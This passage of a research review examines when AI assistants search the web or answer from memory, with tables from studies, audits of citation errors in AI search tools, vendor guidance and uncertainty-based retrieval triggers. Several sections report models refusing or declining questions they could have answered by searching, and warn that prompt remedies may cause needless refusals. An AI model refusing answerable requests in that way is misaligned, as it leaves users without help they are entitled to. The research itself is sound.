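| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Assorted web pages without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

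Each correct answer cost 3.6 times as much with the assorted web pages as with current Wikipedia, which the paper attributes to extra searches after poor results. Models declined just as often with either source, perhaps because useless results don't suggest an answer. Live web search produced the most correct answers but the fewest correct refusals. The web is more likely to contain the answer to a real question, but also a plausible answer to an impossible one. Models did almost as well with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as with a current one, which suggests that few of the answerable questions concerned recent facts.

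Earlier turns in a conversation also influence the model. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of one to nine turns that all ended with the same test questions. When the earlier questions all had answers, the model became less likely to decline the last one as the conversation grew. It also got worse at declining after a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, but stayed stable or improved slightly when all the earlier questions were unanswerable. The cost per correct answer rose in all three cases, which the paper calls a snowball effect. Some of that rise would occur without any extra searching, because the model rereads the whole conversation at each turn. The test covered only one model.

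### Making models decline more often

Xie and colleagues tried four remedies that need no further training. The simplest is to tell the model that the question may be unanswerable and that it should say "I don't know" if so. The second adds worked examples, such as one that declines to name the American president in 2050. The third has the model first classify the question as answerable or not. The fourth changes the document collection rather than the instructions, adding ten artificial documents per question that each explain why information on the topic is unavailable.

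| Remedy | Right answers | Correct declining | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Instruction | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Classify first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Added documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

On average, the three changes to the prompt raised correct declining by 10 to 13 percentage points, lowered answer accuracy by less than two, and saved tokens. But the effects varied widely between models. The plain instruction lowered Llama-3.3-70B's answer accuracy by 5.5 points, while it raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's correct declining by 16.3 points with no loss of accuracy. A developer would have to test the instruction on their own model before relying on it.

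These gains may be smaller in practice. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, so a warning that a question might be unanswerable applied unusually often, and the worked examples closely resembled the test questions. Ordinary users ask mostly answerable questions, so the warning would help less often and could cause more needless refusals. Even with the worked examples, the models answered more than a third of the questions they should have declined.

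The added documents had little effect, which weakens the case that missing negative evidence is the main cause. But Xie and colleagues suggest that the artificial documents may have ranked too low for the search tool to return them, or that the many ordinary documents may have outweighed them. The method would be hard to use anyway, since a developer would have to write documents about each unanswerable question before anyone asked it.

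All the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and some were small even then, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The unanswerable questions came from existing test sets, not from records of what people ask. The researchers acknowledge that real users may word such questions differently, and that some of the questions may become answerable over time, as a question about who will win the 2030 World Cup would.

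### Wrong answers with links attached

Several audits of commercial products have found that answers produced with search are often unreliable, even when the question has an answer, which makes over-searching harder to excuse. None of these audits repeated its questions with search turned off, so they measure how often such answers are wrong or badly sourced, but not how many of the errors searching caused.

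In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The testers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked it to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. This made 1,600 queries in all. The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, since the testers had chosen excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results.

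The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

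Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so a tool could not always reach the article. The testers expected it to decline to answer in those cases. They ran each query once and note that repeating it would probably produce a different response. Identifying an article from an excerpt is also an unusual request, so the error rates are a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get wrong answers.

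*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, used news questions that people do ask. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 responses that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 30 such questions in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. The most common problems were with sourcing (31% of responses), such as a link that did not support the claim, and 20% of responses had significant problems with accuracy.

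Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with below 25% for each of the other three assistants. The prompts asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made good sourcing harder. The broadcasters also have a stake in how assistants treat their work.

Several of the errors show that a model can find the right information and still answer wrongly. Copilot named Francis when asked who the pope was, but said in the same response that he had died on April 21, 2025. When asked about bird flu, it said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

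Across the full set of 3,113 questions, which included some on local topics, the assistants refused to answer only 17, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU also cites a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later as they adopted live web search. Xie and colleagues also found that refusals fell when they added a search tool, although the chatbot companies changed much else about their products that year.

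Responses to the BBC's own questions improved between the two BBC rounds. The share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The comparison is rough because it rests on 362 responses in the first round and 237 in the second, and some of the products changed from paid to free versions.

More recent audits have examined AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted 4.1%, and the retrieved text did not address another 7.0%.

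The cited websites were on average more credible than the others on the first page of results, but a source's credibility had little effect on whether the summary matched it. Choosing more credible pages would therefore not remove most of these errors, which arise when the model summarizes the pages.

Another test gave a less favourable result. At the request of the New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI search summaries on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 reprint of the Times article, reports that accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. But the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links also rose, from 37% to 56%. Only 39% of the February summaries were both correct and fully supported.

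Oumi found no support for about a third of individual claims, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. Part of the gap is probably because Oumi compared each claim only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues collected the full text of the pages. Oumi also sells tools for building AI models and used its own error detector to check the claims. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for.

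One of the errors resembles Copilot's answer about the pope. In response to a question about when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's summary linked to the organization's website, which listed him as a member, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

The quality of the sources may be declining. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that AI search engines cite some AI-generated pages, and warns that these tend to be lower quality. It also cites earlier research that found reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers more often than sites with misinformation did, which would leave search tools with a worse selection.

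Chatbots nevertheless did well in a recent comparison with ordinary search. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

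## How do deployed assistants decide, and when do they fail to search?

An assistant that answers from memory can't detect that the facts have changed, though searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish some guidance on when they intend their models to search, but the guidance doesn't include figures on how often the models follow it.

### Anthropic's two lists

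Anthropic tells developers that Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data. It answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge. The documentation gives four examples of each:

| Claude searches for | Claude answers directly |
|---|---|
| Recent events, news and announcements | Established facts, mathematics, basic science and coding concepts |
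| Current prices, rates, scores and statistics | Creative writing and brainstorming |
| Organizations, people or products that may have changed | Analysis of material already in the conversation |
| Explicit requests to look something up | Greetings and ordinary conversation |

Most of these examples depend on whether the answer changes over time. Few depend on how rare the fact is, although models often fail to recall rare facts. Claude might answer directly when asked for the birth date of a minor nineteenth-century painter, because the date is an established fact, but the date may be missing from its training data, which is a reason to search. Claude would have to judge whether it knows the date, and the lists don't cover how it does that.

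Developers can use the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, to encourage Claude to search more readily or to prefer answering directly. They can also set a maximum number of searches per turn. Failed searches count toward this limit, although Anthropic doesn't charge for them. Once Claude reaches the limit, further attempts return an error. The limit can prevent over-searching but not under-searching. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a separate product for longer tasks, have search on by default and no such limit.

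Anthropic writes the system prompt for the Claude apps. According to its *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses when search is turned on, so outsiders cannot read any instructions about when to search.

### Google's numerical gate

Google once offered developers a more explicit rule. *Gemini API and Google AI Studio now offer Grounding with Google Search* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2024) announced a feature that let the Gemini 1.5 models base responses on search results, which Google calls "grounding". The price was $35 per 1,000 grounded queries. The feature included an optional gate, called dynamic retrieval, to avoid unnecessary searches.

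The gate scored each prompt from 0 to 1, with a higher score if a search was more likely to help. If the score reached a threshold, the system searched. The default threshold was 0.3, and developers could set it anywhere from 0 (always search) to 1 (never search). If they didn't turn the gate on, the system searched for every prompt.

In its documentation from December 2024, Google gave five example scores with comments:

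| Prompt | Score | Google's view of a search | Result at the 0.3 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about peonies | 0.13 | Not needed | No search |
| Suggest a toy for a two-year-old | 0.36 | Not needed | Search |
| Give a recipe for an Asian-inspired guacamole | 0.55 | Useful but not strictly required | Search |
| Explain Agent Builder, a Google product, and its billing | 0.72 | Required | Search |
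| Name the winner of the latest Formula 1 grand prix | 0.97 | Required | Search |

The toy question passes the default threshold even though Google says the answer doesn't need a search. A threshold of 0.6 would have separated the two prompts that require a search from the other three, so the scores ranked these examples sensibly and the unnecessary searches came from the low default. A low threshold can still be reasonable if an outdated answer does much more harm than an unnecessary search, which cost 3.5 cents. A shop whose customers mostly want toy suggestions would be better off with a higher threshold. Google advised developers to collect typical queries, sort them by score and choose a threshold that suited their use.

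Google described the score mainly as a measure of how much up-to-date information would help. It is unclear how well the gate detected questions that depended on old facts the model had never learned. Detecting those would require some signal of the model's confidence.

By April 2025, Google's documentation limited the gate to the Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 models and excluded Gemini 2.0. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *googleSearchRetrieval on gemini 2 flash*, a developer whose app had to show users the sources for every answer asked how to make the new model search every time, since setting the threshold to 0 was no longer possible. A link lets the reader check an answer even if the model could have given the same answer from memory, and the expected-value rule leaves out this reason for searching.

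In the current system, the model itself decides whether a search can improve the answer, then writes and runs one or more queries. In one of Google's examples, the model is asked who won the Euro 2024 football tournament and decides that it needs to look up the result of the final, although the tournament ended more than two years ago and a current model probably has the result in memory. In another, a request to describe Albert Einstein's life might lead to several queries, including one about his early life and one about relativity. Google wrote these examples to explain the output format and the billing, so they are weak evidence of how often Gemini searches for familiar facts.

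For Gemini 3 and newer models, Google charges developers for each search query the model runs, at $14 per 1,000 queries after a free monthly allowance. With older models, developers paid per prompt, however many queries the model ran. Three queries would cost 4.2 cents at the new rate, more than the 3.5 cents Google charged in 2024 for a prompt that used search.

### OpenAI's two interfaces

OpenAI offers developers web search through two interfaces. In the Responses API, OpenAI says, the model can choose whether to search based on the prompt. In Chat Completions, the search model always retrieves information from the web before it responds. OpenAI recommends Chat Completions for search only to developers who already use it that way, but it remains an option for those who want sources with every answer.

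As an example of how the model chooses, OpenAI's *Using tools* says it will "typically" search if a prompt asks for information from after the training cutoff. Developers can override the choice with a setting. For the consumer app, OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also start a search themselves. Like most of Anthropic's examples, this guidance is about recency and does not mention rare facts.

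Asking for a web search in the prompt works only if the developer has provided the tool, as OpenAI warns in its instructions for building agents. An assistant that fails to search may therefore have made a poor decision, or it may have had no search tool.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives more detailed advice on when to stop searching. It recommends that developers write decision rules for judgment calls, including when to search, instead of using words such as "always" and "never". It includes a sample "retrieval budget" for ordinary questions, in which the model starts with one broad search and answers if the top results contain enough support. The model searches again only in certain cases, such as when the results don't answer the main question, a required date or name is missing, or the user asked for a complete list. It should not search again just to improve the wording or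 add examples.

This budget applies once the model has begun to search, so it mostly limits over-searching. The guide also warns against treating a lack of evidence as a factual "no", the mistake in Google's summary about Yo-Yo Ma. OpenAI's guide to its newer models, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no advice on when to search, though it encourages developers to let the model make reasonable assumptions instead of stopping to ask.

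### An audit of five products

Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested five products on their 200 textbook questions and 200 news questions: GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast, Mistral Small, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each product answered every question once with its vendor's search tool available and once without. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer".

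The researchers summarized the decisions in two scores, each from −1 to 1. The Net Awareness Score covers the news questions, which should lead to a search:

- **+1** if the product searched and answered correctly
- **−1** if it did not search, unless it answered correctly and gave a sound reason
- **0** in all other cases, such as a search that failed to produce the right answer

The Knowledge Integrity Score covers the textbook questions, which the product should answer from memory:

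- **+1** for a correct answer with a sound reason and no search
- **−1** for searching or declining
- **0** in all other cases

The final score is the average over the questions. For example, GPT-5 mini searched and answered correctly on 154 of the 200 news questions. On another six, it did not search and then declined or answered wrongly. These results alone would give a Net Awareness Score of (154 − 6) ÷ 200 = 0.74. However, an AI judge also decided whether the model's reasons were sound by comparing them with a reference explanation. It rejected the reasons for some of the correct answers given without a search, which lowered the score to 0.72.

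| Product | Searched on news questions | Searched on textbook questions | Net Awareness Score | Knowledge Integrity Score | Knowledge Integrity Score without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | −0.15 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The table omits Gemini because the researchers' software recorded a search for every Gemini response, whether or not Gemini had searched. The figures for Claude are also doubtful. Claude declined to answer 79 of the 124 news questions on which the software recorded a search, and 31 of those refusals referred to a "future" or "fictional" date. This suggests that the search results never reached the step that produced the final answer.

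GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used search well. It raised their accuracy on the news questions from 37% and 24%, respectively, to 83%. Their Knowledge Integrity Scores understate their reliability on textbook questions. Every product answered at least 98.5% of those questions correctly without search, and nearly all the points these two lost there came from the judge's verdicts on their reasons.

Mistral Small gained almost nothing from its search tool, answering 39% of the news questions correctly without it and 42% with it. It searched on only 39 of the 191 questions with usable results, and answered 38 of those correctly. Of the 152 questions where it did not search, it declined to answer 90, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong. It declined about the same share of news questions with the tool (47%) as without it (43%).

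Pathirage and Srijomkwan suggest that Mistral Small may detect that it lacks information without searching for it, but add that it may just tend to decline questions. The results without search are evidence against a general tendency to decline, because all five products declined at most 0.5% of the textbook questions. Mistral Small distinguished between the two kinds of question to some extent, but when it lacked an answer in memory, it often declined instead of searching.

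Mistral Small's low score of −0.51 depends partly on the researchers' penalty for declining a question without searching first. It would score about 0.09 if declining without a search counted as 0 instead of −1, and every correct answer without a search also counted as 0. The penalty is reasonable for a product with a working search tool, since GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast found the right answer in about 85% of their searches on the news questions. It would make less sense for questions that no search can answer.

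### Questions without time words

Whether the products searched depended partly on how the question was worded. The table compares the 117 news questions that contained a time word, such as "latest", "today" or a recent year, with the 83 that did not.

| Product | Searched, with a time word | Searched, without a time word | Net Awareness Score, with a time word | Net Awareness Score, without a time word |
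|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | −0.28 | −0.81 |

When the news questions had no time word, Mistral Small almost stopped searching. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast still searched on most of them, so they must have relied on other clues as well.

This matters because people often leave out time words when they mean "now". A user who asks "Who runs the company?" or "How much is the fee?" usually wants the current answer. The drop in search rates suggests that adding "currently" or "as of today" might prompt more searches, but the researchers did not test the same question with and without such words. The two groups of questions may have differed in other ways, such as how easy the answers were to guess.

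The test also can't show whether time words cause unnecessary searches, because almost none of the textbook questions contained one. To find out, researchers would need questions that mention a recent year but have well-known answers, such as who won the American presidential election in 2024.

### Problems with the audit

Pathirage and Srijomkwan meant to tell every model in their test to search only for current information or obscure facts that it did not know. When they checked their code, they found that GPT-5 mini had never received this instruction, while Grok 4 Fast had received it along with a stray sentence about extracting invoice data. Differences in the results could therefore come from the prompts as well as the products.

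The instruction may have discouraged Mistral Small from searching, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 Fast was also given it and searched on 90% of the news questions. The instruction mentions current information, so it may also have strengthened the effect of time words. That too is only a partial explanation, because GPT-5 mini was not given the instruction and still searched less often when questions had no time words.

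The software detected searches differently for each product, and the researchers did not save the raw output needed to check every method. For three products, accuracy provides a rough check. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast became much more accurate with a search tool, and Mistral Small did not, which fits their recorded search rates. Gemini's accuracy on the news questions rose from 32% to 59% with search, so it must have searched at least sometimes, but the test doesn't show how selectively.

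Some questions were faulty. A few referred to "the article" without naming it, so even a search couldn't answer them. One assumed that a television series would return on "Sunday, November 18, 2025", which was a Tuesday. Another asked when a company's share price had peaked in the past year, and the answer changed once the price rose again. AI models wrote and checked the questions, and no person validated them. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched and then declined to answer about 12% of the news questions, and the researchers think faulty questions probably account for some of these cases.

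Each product answered each question only once per condition, so the results don't show how much its decisions vary between attempts. Small differences, such as the 0.01 between GPT-5 mini's and Grok 4 Fast's awareness scores, are too small to be meaningful. The gap between searching on 90% and 20% of the news questions is far too large to be due to chance, though a different prompt or a better-designed connection to the search tool might have narrowed it.

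All five products date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may behave differently. An audit of newer models would have to check when they search as well as how often. In *To Call or Not to Call*, GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but its searches did not raise its average score, apparently because it often searched in the wrong cases.

### When familiar content replaces a lookup

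Models can also under-search when the task requires a lookup. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, may be instructed to find something in a particular set of documents. If the subject is familiar, it may answer from memory instead of opening the documents.

*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, had to find an entry in a store of numbered pages, with ten entries per page, and submit its value. In one version, the store had two levels of index, so the model had to open the main index, open the index for the right section, read the page and copy the value.

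Mainen filled the store with three kinds of content. The first was random strings of letters, which the model could not have learned beforehand. The second was a numbered list in which each item's value matched its number, so item 247 had the value 247. The third was one-sentence encyclopedia facts about words such as "abattoir" and "acetylene", subjects that were almost certainly covered in the model's training data. The table gives the share of correct answers with the two-level index, with most figures based on 30 attempts.

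| Entries in the store | Random strings | Numbers | Encyclopedia facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 200 | 95% | 100% | 27% |
| 500 | 90% | 100% | 43% |

With 200 encyclopedia facts, the median number of pages read was zero. In 22 of the 30 attempts, the model used up its allowance of 100,000 tokens. Mainen explains this as a competition between following the steps of the lookup and writing something plausible from memory. Random strings can only be looked up, but when the subject is familiar, the model is more likely to write an answer before the lookup is complete.

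The model saved no effort by skipping the lookup, because it kept making tool calls without reading the page it needed. With 500 entries, the median attempt used 100,597 tokens for the encyclopedia facts and 1,897 for the numbers.

Familiarity probably isn't the only cause. With a simpler one-level index, the same model correctly answered 100% of the questions about encyclopedia facts when the store held up to 200 entries, and 90% when it held 500. The failure therefore required both familiar content and a longer lookup. The numbers were also easy to guess, yet the model read the page every time, so being able to guess the answer was not enough to make it skip the lookup. The encyclopedia entries were full sentences, unlike the short strings and numbers, which may also have mattered.

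The result may not apply to newer models. Mainen retested GPT-5.4 on the random strings, and it made no errors with either index. But the retest did not include the encyclopedia facts, which had caused the problem.

An employee might ask how many days they have to submit a travel claim. A model that saw hundreds of travel policies in training may give a typical deadline, such as 30 days, when the company's own policy allows only 14. Anthropic's lists would not clearly prevent this error, because the question seems to ask for a stable fact and contains no time word.

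Mainen recommends using language models to build an index, because understanding the documents helps to organize them, and using an ordinary program to find the right page in it. In the office example, the software would fetch the travel policy before the model began to write. The model then couldn't skip the lookup, but the software would retrieve a document even when the model didn't need one.

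## How can a system detect that a model's memory is not enough?

To search only when memory falls short, a system has to estimate whether a question falls inside the model's knowledge boundary, the line between questions the model can answer reliably from memory and those it cannot. Developers cannot observe this boundary directly, so they rely on signals such as the probabilities of the words in a draft answer, disagreement between several drafts, the model's internal states, a classifier's estimate of the question's difficulty, and output stating that the model needs help.

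### Scoring a draft answer

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If the one it writes has a low probability, other continuations were also plausible. FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses low probability as a signal to search. For each sentence of the answer, the model first writes a draft without searching. If any token's probability is below a threshold, the system searches, adds the results to the input and has the model rewrite the sentence. Otherwise, it keeps the draft.

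The system can also use the draft to write its search query, because the words the model gave low probability show which information is missing. *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (Dhole, 2025) gives an example from a system modelled on FLARE. A user asks which film's director died first, *Promised Heaven* or *Fire Over England*. The model has written that Eldar Ryazanov, who directed the first, died on November 30, 2015, but it has no date for William K. Howard, who directed the second, so the system searches for the date of Howard's death instead of repeating the user's whole question.

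Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, score the whole draft instead of looking for one weak token. For a draft of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the uncertainty score is:

u = −(1/T) × ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)

The score is 0 if every token had a probability of 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system searches.

Suppose a model drafts "April 30, 1916" when asked for Claude Shannon's birth date, and each of the three parts is one token. Let their probabilities be 0.99 for "April", 0.80 for "30" and 0.97 for "1916". Their product is 0.768, its negative natural logarithm is 0.264, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.088. The system searches if the score is above a threshold, so it answers from memory with a threshold of 0.1 but searches with a threshold of 0.05. That search is unnecessary because the draft is correct.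 A lower threshold catches more wrong drafts but also leads to more unnecessary searches.

Averaging can hide a low-probability token. If the model drafts the full sentence "Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916", and each of the five extra words has a probability of 0.999, the score falls to 0.034. With a threshold of 0.05, the system no longer searches, although the probability of the day has not changed. FLARE's rule depends on the least probable token, so with a threshold of 0.85 it would search with or without the extra words. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by asking the model for a single word or phrase.

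### What moving the threshold does

Chen and colleagues tested their trigger on five question sets with Qwen2.5 models from 2024, using strict thresholds. A score of 0.01 corresponds to an average token probability of about 99%, and a score of 0.001 to about 99.9%.

As the researchers raised the threshold, the model answered more questions from memory, but those answers became steadily less accurate. Searching made answers worse when the draft's uncertainty was very low, and helped more as uncertainty rose. A good threshold therefore makes the model search for some questions but not all. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters. An answer counts as right only if it exactly matches a reference answer.

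| Threshold | Searched, all five sets | Right, all five sets | Searched, TriviaQA | Right, TriviaQA | Searched, HotpotQA | Right, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 100% | 39.8% | 100% | 64.6% | 100% | 40.5% |
| 0.001 | 83.5% | 40.3% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 83.9% | 40.7% |
| 0.01 | 70.5% | 40.3% | 54.4% | 67.2% | 72.7% | 39.9% |
| Never search | 0% | 31.9% | 0% | 62.5% | 0% | 25.3% |

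The model could answer many of the trivia questions in TriviaQA from memory. With the higher threshold, the system skipped almost half of the searches on these questions and gave more right answers than when it always searched. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, and the higher threshold slightly reduced accuracy on them. If a developer tuned the threshold on TriviaQA, the system would therefore search too little on the harder HotpotQA questions.

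The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, could answer fewer questions from memory, so the trigger could skip fewer searches. At a threshold of 0.01, the trigger skipped 16% of searches with almost no change in accuracy.

The first three rows of the table use the same improved search method, so the differences between them come from the trigger. Ordinary retrieval on every question scored 38.8%, and most of the paper's comparisons use this lower baseline. The 72-billion-parameter system's best average, 40.5% at a threshold of 0.005, is 1.6 points above ordinary retrieval but only 0.6 points above the improved method without a trigger.

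The system has to write and score a draft before it can decide whether to search, which offsets some of the savings. If it then searches on 70% of the questions and answers those again, it writes about 1.7 answers per question on average. This is worthwhile when a search is slower or more expensive than a short draft, but many document stores can return results faster than a large model can write.

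Chen and colleagues start from a condition much like the expected-value rule, but without costs or penalties. A system should search if the chance of finding the right passages, multiplied by the chance of answering correctly from them, exceeds the chance of being right from memory. The uncertainty score indicates only the chance of being right from memory. Two drafts with the same score can therefore both trigger a search, even if the answer to one question is in Wikipedia and the answer to the other is nowhere online.

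### Disagreement and internal states

Many developers can't see token probabilities, because the company that runs the model doesn't provide them. These developers can instead ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If the model gives a different birthplace each time, it probably doesn't know where the person was born.

The simplest way to compare two answers is to count the words they share. "Petoskey, Michigan" and "Gaylord, Michigan" contain three distinct words in total and share one, so their similarity is one-third. The system averages this score over all pairs of answers and searches if the average is too low. This measure gives "Paris" and "the French capital" a score of zero, so other versions use a second model to group the answers by meaning.

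Dhole tested several of these measures with a version of GPT-3, on questions that usually required two facts. The two best measures beat a system that always searched in a test of 25 or slightly fewer questions, but not in a test of 75. Always searching took about 4.6 searches per question and scored 0.58 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer. The best disagreement measure took 2.2 searches and scored 0.56, while the word-sharing measure took 1.9 and scored 0.52. Dhole concludes that it may be better to search every time when searching takes few resources, because comparing answers requires the model to generate several extra ones.

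Answers that differ in wording may still come from similar internal states, the long lists of numbers that a model calculates as it processes text. Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SEAKR*, use these states as a trigger:

1. The model writes 20 continuations of the same prompt.
2. For each one, the system records the state of the model's middle layer at the point where the text ends.
3. It combines the 20 states into one number, which is small if they are similar and large if they differ.
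4. If the number exceeds a threshold, the system searches.

With Llama 2, a model from 2023, SeaKR scored 39.7% for word overlap on HotpotQA, compared with 34.2% for DRAGIN, a system related to FLARE. But SeaKR also used its uncertainty score to choose among the retrieved passages and between two ways of reasoning from them. Yao and colleagues found that these choices improved the results more than the decision about when to search. SeaKR needs access to the model's internals, which outside developers don't have for Claude, Gemini or the main GPT models.

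### Asking a classifier or the model itself

A classifier can decide whether to look something up without needing a draft answer from the model. Adaptive-RAG uses T5-large, a small language model, to sort questions into its three groups. But the classifier's only input is the question, and "When was this painter born?" looks easy whether the painter is Picasso or someone mentioned briefly in a local archive. Chen and colleagues add that a classifier's decisions may not suit a different answering model, because one model may know the answer to a question that another doesn't.

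In one experiment, researchers asked two Qwen2.5 models whether each question needed outside information, and searched only if the answer was "Yes". The 7-billion-parameter model answered "Yes" for 0.1% of the questions, although it answered only 23% correctly from memory. The 72-billion-parameter model answered "Yes" for 51%. Searching only for those questions gave 38.5% accuracy, almost the same as the 38.8% from ordinary retrieval on every question. But when the researchers used the larger model's judgments to decide when the smaller one should search, the smaller model's accuracy was 32.0%, compared with 35.8% when it always searched.

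The paper presents the uncertainty score as better than these yes-or-no statements. This is clear for the small model, whose statements were useless, but less clear for the large one. With ordinary retrieval, the large model reached 39.6% using the uncertainty trigger at its strictest threshold, about a point more than with the statements, but it searched on 83.5% of the questions instead of 51%. A fair comparison would have given both methods the same number of searches.

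### Simple scores against elaborate pipelines

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of triggers. It compares 27 general-purpose uncertainty scores and eight systems designed for adaptive retrieval, all using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. Each was tested on 500 questions from each of six question sets, and an answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer.

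The table compares two of the simple scores with six of the systems. Most questions in Natural Questions require one fact, while those in 2WikiMultiHopQA require several. IRCoT searches again after each step of reasoning until it has an answer, and Rowen compares answers in English and Chinese as well as answers from different models. The columns for calls and searches give averages per question.

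| Method | Right, one fact | Model calls, one fact | Searches, one fact | Right, several facts | Model calls, several facts | Searches, several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 1.0 | 0 | 31.8% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 37.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Similarity of repeated answers | 51.2% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 37.6% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average token uncertainty | 49.8% | 1.9 | 0.9 | 37.8% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
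| IRCoT | 47.8% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 45.4% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 45.4% | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| FLARE | 45.0% | 3.1 | 2.1 | 42.4% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 45.6% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| SeaKR | 40.6% | 14.6 | 1.0 | 39.8% | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| Rowen (hybrid) | 49.4% | 55.0 | 7.3 | 44.4% | 61.8 | 7.9 |

On questions that required one fact, the simple scores matched or slightly beat the elaborate systems and needed far fewer calls than most of them. With only 500 questions, a difference of a point or two could be chance. On questions that required several facts, the paper describes the results as comparable, but the table shows a gap of about 8 points between the simple scores and DRAGIN. The gap was smaller on two other sets of multi-fact questions.

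The elaborate systems probably did better there because they searched more than once, not because they were better at detecting gaps in memory. IRCoT uses no uncertainty score and did as well as Adaptive-RAG. The simple triggers could start at most one search, so even if they had always decided correctly whether to search, they could not have retrieved the second or third fact.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted whether the model could answer from memory, which they call self-knowledge. One measure is the chance that a method assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong than to one it gets right. Random guessing would score 0.50. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, DRAGIN scored 0.46 despite having the highest accuracy, while average token uncertainty scored 0.68 and Adaptive-RAG 0.71. SeaKR scored 0.78 on TriviaQA, the best result there,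 but 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it tended to be more uncertain about questions the model could answer than about those it couldn't.

Even the better scores are far from reliable, which limits how many searches they avoid. On 2WikiMultiHopQA and SQuAD, the five best simple triggers started a search for at least 93% of the questions. They avoided the most searches on TriviaQA, where a trigger based on the most uncertain token searched for only 22% of the questions and reached 65.0% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for always searching and 63.6% for never searching.

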